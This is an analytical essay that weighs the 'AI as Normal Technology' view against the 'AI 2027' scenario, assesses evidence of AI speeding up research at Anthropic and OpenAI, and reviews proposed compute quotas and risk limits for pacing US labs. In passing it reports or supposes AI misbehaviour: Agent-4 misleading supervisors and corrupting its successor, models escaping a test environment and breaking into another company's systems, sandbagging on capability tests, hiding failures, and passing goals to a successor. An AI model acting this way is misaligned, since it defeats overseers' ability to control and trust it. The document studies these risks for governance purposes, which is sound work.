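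"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main example. Factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric power and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after Edison's first central power station, when manufacturers had rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. The number of people who use a technology can also be a misleading measure of how much they use it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

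Adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about fifty uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

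Learning is also slower when errors can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software gathers better data, but developers had to proceed cautiously on real roads, and the process took more than two decades.

The AI Futures Project responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of the essay's claims, starting with the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. An obvious problem with the historical examples is that hospitals had good reason to distrust the sepsis tool, which performed poorly. They might adopt a system much faster if it were clearly more reliable than their doctors and could do most of the work of fitting itself into their records and routines.

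Whether such a system is close is partly an empirical question. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan described his group's tests of models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which included whether a model gave consistent results and detected its own failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points. A business can hand over the 70 percent of tasks that an AI always gets right, but it can do much less with an AI that fails unpredictably on 30 percent of all tasks.

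### Why they expect people to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. In the keynote, Narayanan argued that learning and tools limit human performance at most tasks far more than biology does. Someone from the ancient world would find a modern person superintelligent, though their brains are alike. In his view, AI is another such tool, so the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. He also thinks many tasks are like forecasting the weather a year ahead, where no amount of intelligence would help much.

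On this view, as AI does more of the work, people's jobs turn into directing and checking it, much as a crane operator controls a machine that does the lifting. Auditing, monitoring and fail-safes help them do this. Narayanan does not think this will happen automatically. He argued that a world in which AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people would already be a catastrophe for democracy and human dignity, even if the systems had good goals. He wants laws and politics to prevent it.

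Agent-4 is a hard case for this argument. OpenBrain's staff monitor it and can switch it off, but no longer understand its work well enough to judge it. If supervisors have to rely on other AI systems to know what is happening, "people using AI" may not be a separate side in the contest. The AI Futures Project therefore rejects the idea that control is enough unless the AI is also aligned, meaning that it actually has the goals its developers intended.

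### Resilience instead of restrictions

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is a normal technology. He accepted that it would change the job market slowly but thought its dangers were abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They based their case against restrictions on what restrictions can achieve.

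Limits on nuclear weapons work, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep a dangerous ability scarce, a government would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control what researchers publish. One discovery that made training much cheaper could then defeat these controls, and society would have few other defences.

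Resilience means helping society withstand and recover from attacks, wherever they come from. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and the lasting response was better software, faster fixes and payments to people who reported flaws. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release can give defenders useful time. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which the US government has not been good at.

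These measures are suited to stopping an attacker who uses AI as a tool. They would also hinder an escaped AI that was trying to break into computers or order pathogens. But they would not have helped OpenBrain's committee decide whether Agent-4 could be trusted to build Agent-5.

### The point of disagreement

In *AI as Normal Technology*, both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed at which laboratories invent better methods does not directly affect the world. In *AI 2027*, nearly all the important events happen before the public can use the systems involved. The company that builds the AI is also the first to use it, and most of the reasons hospitals adopt AI slowly are weak or absent in that company. It needs no regulator's permission to let a model write its research code, its employees are unusually good at using AI, and a failed experiment usually wastes only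 computing time.

There are two disputes, over whether progress inside a laboratory can run far ahead of adoption outside it and whether such a lead would be dangerous in itself. Narayanan and Kapoor can largely grant the first point, since their economic argument holds however fast invention is. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the lead would be dangerous, because an AI in a laboratory can corrupt its successor, mislead its supervisors and gain influence over officials long before the wider economy has reorganised around it. Narayanan thinks that gaining power over the world still depends on slow external processes. A cure for cancer, for example, needs clinical trials that can take ten to fifteen years.

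That example is better evidence about benefits than about harm. A medicine has to be safe for thousands of patients, whereas a cyberattack can succeed without anyone's approval, as Kapoor and Narayanan recognise in the case of human attackers. Assuming a speed between the two accounts would not settle the disagreement either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they find it hard to identify a middle ground. A takeoff at half the speed of *AI 2027* would still be dangerous for the reasons given in that scenario, and someone who believes that the danger comes only with deployment would not be worried even by a faster one.

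### How the forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the predicted measures was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the takeoff, which takes a year in the scenario, would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The February result depends on the averaging method, since counting each prediction equally instead of grouping them into categories gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

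Most other forecasters had expected less progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, but AI reached 94 percent by September. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

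These results are about invention, which Narayanan and Kapoor never said would be slow. The results do weaken one argument in the July keynote, where Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere near the great "eureka moments" of human science, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Because mathematicians can check a proof, the results are weaker evidence about work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

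The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts most in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this estimate that AI alone was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

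They then estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways:

- Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending what employees report about how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
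- Keeping only those runs of their model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a much smaller speed-up in May.

The authors expect this milestone in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several of their methods rely on evidence from the same company, so the agreement between methods is less reassuring than it looks. METR's own range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3. The group has not worked out why its earlier model was wrong, so keeping the runs that match one new observation may not fix the model. Tadepalli adds that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration, which would mean that less of it came from AI doing research.

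A comparison by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points the other way. It uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success. *AI 2027* implied lengths 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. Part of this gap exists because the forecasts were based on tidy benchmark tasks, while work inside a company is messy. Still, the gap helps explain how research could speed up without AI taking it over. A company can get much faster while its staff still have to divide the work into pieces, connect the results and notice when something has gone wrong.

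### What the economic figures can show

AI's effects outside the laboratories have been modest. Kapoor and Narayanan summarize the evidence for slow change that Thompson gave in May 2026: GDP growth had so far been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Todd also found no large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters had predicted.

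Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, and their *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) makes the same case for programming, the profession in which AI has advanced furthest. But AI sales have grown quickly. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Companies are evidently willing to pay for AI well before they have reorganised around it. Their spending shows that they have adopted it in some form, but not that it has made them much more productive.

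Economic figures are weak evidence of whether a rapid takeoff is near. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year by July, roughly 0.1 percent of world output, so even very fast growth in their revenue would not yet show in the world total. *AI 2027* also places the decisive months inside one company, before AI has transformed most other industries, so ordinary GDP growth in 2026 is compatible with both accounts. Evidence about how research is changing inside the laboratories is more useful for distinguishing the two.

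Narayanan addressed some of that evidence in September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI was doing. He thinks that even if AI automated every well-defined task, people would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to check what the AI is doing. But he thinks this arrangement could break down under "full RSI", recursive self-improvement in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. He considers this closed loop a more important and practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

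That concedes a lot to the other side, because on this view a closed research loop is dangerous even if the company never releases the model. Narayanan still doubts that the loop would lead to superintelligence and expects people to remain necessary longer than Kokotajlo does. But both would now want to know how much of the research inside an AI company still depends on people.

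## Measured acceleration inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For years, outsiders could judge the pace of research inside AI companies only from released models and the companies' own statements. Two better sources appeared in November 2026. METR published an assessment of Anthropic after spending eleven weeks there, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Both point to a recent acceleration, though they measure different things, and the cause is harder to establish than the acceleration.

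### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

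The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark tracks progress only over a limited range, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 percent. The index covers a wider range by combining many benchmarks. A statistical model assigns an ability to each AI model and a difficulty to each benchmark, choosing the values that best predict the scores. This puts AI models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the data using METR's recent trend line, which rises by about 29 points a year. This implies a rate of about 15 points a year before.

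| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with that conclusion. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have rated Anthropic's older models too low, which would make its progress since then look too fast, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

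The shape of the curve is also disputed. Based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, when it introduced Claude Mythos, a more capable family of models, in April 2026, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule this out. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the points quite well, which would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one.

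Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping rival developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

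METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it, which is more than most outside reviewers of AI companies get. It also admitted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. The benchmark trend is consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling. METR says the redacted evidence points to a factor of about two, but readers cannot check this.

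### How much of it comes from AI

A company can speed up by adding chips or staff, finding a better method, or having AI do some of the research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for the 80 percent estimate are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

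Two objections to the 80 percent deserve attention. Karthik Tadepalli makes the first in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). Ruling out training compute does not rule out the compute that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

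software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress rises by 46 percent. If the company also doubles its experiment compute, progress doubles, and AI labour accounts for less than half of the gain. Tadepalli also puts AI's share of the gain at Anthropic below 50 percent.

AI may still be the underlying cause of the acceleration, because the extra chips were worth buying only once researchers could use them. But a limit on experiment compute would remove much of the acceleration under Tadepalli's account and less of it under METR's, which matters for anyone trying to slow AI development.

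The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises the second objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still running. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

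This is a serious alternative, and the public figures do not rule it out. It fits METR's view that the acceleration began partly for reasons other than AI. Unlike its critics, METR saw Anthropic's internal metrics on reinforcement learning, and it still attributed most of the present pace to AI. Outsiders without that access cannot check whether the metrics settle the matter.

### Anthropic's own reports

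Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, presented evidence of acceleration inside the company. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to Anthropic's codebase as in 2024, and by May its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of that code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, as without any AI. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the poll probably overstates it somewhat.

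Anthropic's repeated tests are more useful because they give each model the same task. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The goal and scoring are fixed in advance, so the test measures only how well Claude carries out an experiment that somebody else chose.

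Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had led a session in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose idea was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 percent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. Claude's research judgment seems to be improving, but the first set of results is weak evidence of how it compares with a person's over a whole project, because it covers only moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

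By August, Anthropic was more cautious about ruling out a doubling of research speed, which its safety policy uses as a threshold. In its public Risk Report, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

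The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was defensible, but it suggested more certainty than the evidence supported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

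Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes. Models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. Surveys are a weak substitute. METR (2026) reviewed the previous risk report in May and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people have difficulty estimating how much AI helps them.

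### From more code to faster research

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because researchers also read, think, discuss results and wait for experiments. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the gain in research. In his simplest model, a researcher used to spend half the working day on code, and the value of the work is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, the value is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

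Kwa found that the overall gain is close to 2.8 almost regardless of how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement for thinking, researchers will spend the hours they save on thinking, so the eightfold rise in code must have come from an enormous speed-up in coding. If code is a good replacement, they will spend nearly the whole day coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour would produce the same amount of code.

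The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold and Kwa's result to about 2.1. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as small tools nobody would have bothered to write by hand. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that the real increase in code might be only 2.5-fold, which would put the gain at about 1.6, compared with Kwa's own central guess of 2.5.

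Software progress speeds up less than the researchers do. In Greenblatt's formula, researchers who work 2.5 times as fast with the same experiment compute make software progress about 1.7 times as fast. So even without very pessimistic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code less than doubles the speed of progress.

Cotra works backwards, asking how much faster researchers must be if overall progress has doubled. If better software used to supply between half and two thirds of progress, with the rest coming from more training compute, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must now be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses 2 to 3. Software progress needs both labour and experiments, and if the two are equally important, labour must rise by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy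 discoveries sooner, so the required increase in labour grows with time. Cotra's rough figure for now is 10 times, and Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

A tenfold gain here means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

Some of the gap between Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 reflects real change since the spring, when Kwa's data was collected, and some arises because Kwa counted only help with coding. But Cotra's calculation also assumes that experiment compute did not accelerate. If Anthropic expanded it in step with labour, as Tadepalli suspects, the squaring no longer applies and the requirement falls to 2 or 3 times, close to Kwa's figure, before any allowance for harder discoveries. The growth rate of Anthropic's experiment compute may therefore matter more to the argument than any further survey of its staff.

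### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures come from an earlier stage of a model's development. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity is the same information on another scale:

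loss = average of −ln(the model's probability for the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and lower perplexity are both better. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which he argued that developers should use perplexity to inform shared safety standards. METR then fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss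 uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

The ratio is so large partly because the first number is so small. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Because loss misses most of the progress made from 2023 to 2025, a sevenfold acceleration in loss cannot mean that AI progress as a whole sped up that much.

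The bend may not mean that AI is speeding up the research either. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks it reflects OpenAI catching up. The company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this reading, OpenAI used a backlog of ordinary human research all at once, and larger training runs followed quickly because it already had the chips. This explains the timing of the bend well. If it is right, the decline should become gentler once the backlog runs out.

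The measurement is also open to doubt. The sample of code is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can shift the scores if nobody corrects for it. That change came well before 2026, so it could distort the early part of the curve but would not cause the recent fall.

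METR has a hypothesis for why the loss curve bends in 2026 when broader capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a short research note of 5 December, in which METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model that gains a lot from writing out long reasoning can do well on tests despite a mediocre loss.

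Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but stressed that it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

The figures still matter for the feedback loop because AI may be well placed to speed up pretraining research. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Greenblatt commented that an automated researcher could find many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing them. The experiments were tiny by the standards of a leading company, and data quality may matter less for large models. Pachocki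 expects a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

### Work that is hard to check

Most of the evidence so far concerns tasks with a clear right answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because a computer can score millions of attempts automatically, which it cannot do when the task is choosing a research direction.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks that models can complete was still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part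 of AI research, and METR's staff are well qualified to judge the results, so this is better evidence about research judgment than another coding score. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR similarly found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers there spoke of "signs of life".

Toner and colleagues note that some observers regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The results on judgment give that view some support, but such an extension could still double the speed of research. Anthropic responds to such doubts by arguing that great ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well.

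Anthropic also acknowledges that the slowest remaining step limits the whole process, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. The limit depends on how much of the work people still do. If they must do half of it at their old speed, research can at most double in pace, however fast AI does the rest, but if they must do only 5 percent, research could become up to twenty times as fast. A permanent human role therefore doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff, although a shortage of compute might stop the acceleration before the human work does.

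### Whether a doubling can run away

In a runaway loop, AI progress keeps speeding up because of what the faster research produces. If the pace doubled and then held steady, safety teams would have half as much time between one level of capability and the next, but this would not be a runaway loop. It would also fall short of the three years of progress in one year that Davidson and Houlden used as their first threshold for a software explosion.

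To look for acceleration in capability scores, Epoch AI compares several kinds of curve, including a straight line with one bend and curves that steepen continuously. The present data can hardly distinguish these two, because over a single year a bend looks much like the beginning of an exponential, but they lead to very different forecasts. Cotra shows that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Forecasters have also underestimated acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

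To keep up the doubled pace, Anthropic needs more help from AI each month, because the remaining discoveries get harder and it cannot hire people much faster than before. If its next few models stay on the same straight line while AI takes over more of the work, the extra help is only offsetting the extra difficulty, as expected with an r of about 1. If the line steepens again without faster growth in experiment compute to explain it, AI's help in building better AI is probably making progress accelerate.

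## A plan for slowing US labs with compute quotas and risk limits

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow such a loop. In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signers requested "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace.

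The letter's signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

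The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easier to sign but left "pacing" undefined. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter badly understated the danger. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that still nobody knew what pacing meant or how to enforce it.

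The AI Futures Project had tried to answer both questions in August with *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of rules that the US government could impose on American companies. The group spent most of a week drafting the proposals and called them tentative. The simplest would stop development altogether, and the most ambitious would limit the risk that each company may create.

### A pause with the chips still running

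To stop development at short notice, the government could order AI companies to use their computing power only to serve customers and to leave any spare chips idle. The companies couldn't train new models, but they could keep selling access to their existing ones, so a pause would cost them much less than switching off all their chips.

Auditors would only have to check whether each job on a company's chips was answering a real customer's request. The AI Futures Project would place them inside the companies, with access similar to that of privileged employees. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

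A company could cheat by disguising research as sales. For example, a friendly outside firm could pay to generate training data with the company's model, then give the data back to the company. The company could also save its customers' conversations and train on them later. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on anything saved from customer use. Even so, human researchers could keep looking for cheaper ways to run models, and companies could stockpile data to use after the pause.

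This kind of pause gives people more time at whatever level AI has reached when the order is given. It also deprives the company's safety researchers of chips, because auditors would struggle to distinguish safety experiments from other research. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

### Quotas for customers, safety and capabilities

One such rule would divide each company's computing power. In the group's example, at least 70 percent goes to customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making AI more capable.

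The safety quota is the hardest to enforce because much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a company knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does. The plan would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety quota. A company that used this quota to improve its models would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then mostly check whether the company had published the work, instead of judging what it was for.

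A company that must publish its experiments may keep its best methods out of them, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models. The group would allow some secrecy, for instance about a model's architecture, and let researchers appeal to auditors for more. It would start with a safety quota of about 5 percent, small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise the quota once the publication rules worked.

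The government would also measure the capabilities of AI models, including unreleased ones, and tighten the quotas if progress was too fast. Companies could respond by training their models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by using AI to search the company's research records.

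How much quotas would slow progress depends on the share of computing power that companies now use for research. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo guessed that the share was about half, and that cutting it to 20 percent would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. Greenblatt's formula from the previous section gives a similar answer. If experiments get 40 percent as much compute and researchers' labour stays the same, software progress slows by about a third. If AI does all the labour and its compute is cut in the same proportion, progress slows by 60 percent. A fixed quota would therefore slow progress more as AI took over the research.

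The group's most specific estimate came in November, when Larsen and Dean (2026) calculated in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They thought this would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and wanted to use the year to set up a more durable arrangement.

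Any such cap relies on accurate accounts of how chips are used. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing rule needs these accounts, including rules that aren't about compute, because a company can break almost any rule on chips that nobody is watching. In the full version of the November proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic audits would not stop a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, a company allowed to use 5 percent for capabilities research under the August quotas could more than double that share unnoticed.

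Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, used an economic model to compare taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early on, reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

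This challenges the quotas, which would give most of the freed chips to customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent, while the share for non-capabilities research rises only from 4 to 11 percent. But Gan's result depends on how readily extra compute turns into knowledge about safety. Kokotajlo thinks the slow part may be discovering failures that a capable AI is hiding, and having to restart training several times as researchers find them. More chips would speed up some of that work, but he doubts a few months would be enough.

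### A limit on assessed risk

Slowing progress reduces the chance of a takeover only indirectly, so the AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit that chance itself. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would study a company's plans for a given period and estimate the chance that they would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

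The assessors would first have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A billion deaths would be an unmistakable sign, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. The group prefers an earlier sign, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, though it admits that earlier signs are vaguer and harder to agree on.

A risk limit can slow development when time is most valuable. Suppose the first half of takeoff would take a year at full speed, and the second half three months. A quota that halved the speed throughout would add a year to the first half but only three months to the second, when AI would be most dangerous and could also help most with safety research. Under a risk limit, a company could move quickly while the danger was low but would have to slow down as the danger grew.

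The company could also reduce its assessed risk in other ways. It could withdraw a model that staff caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or pay for more monitoring. A quota doesn't reward any of these steps, and neither does the group's remaining option, a minimum age for the models that companies use in research.

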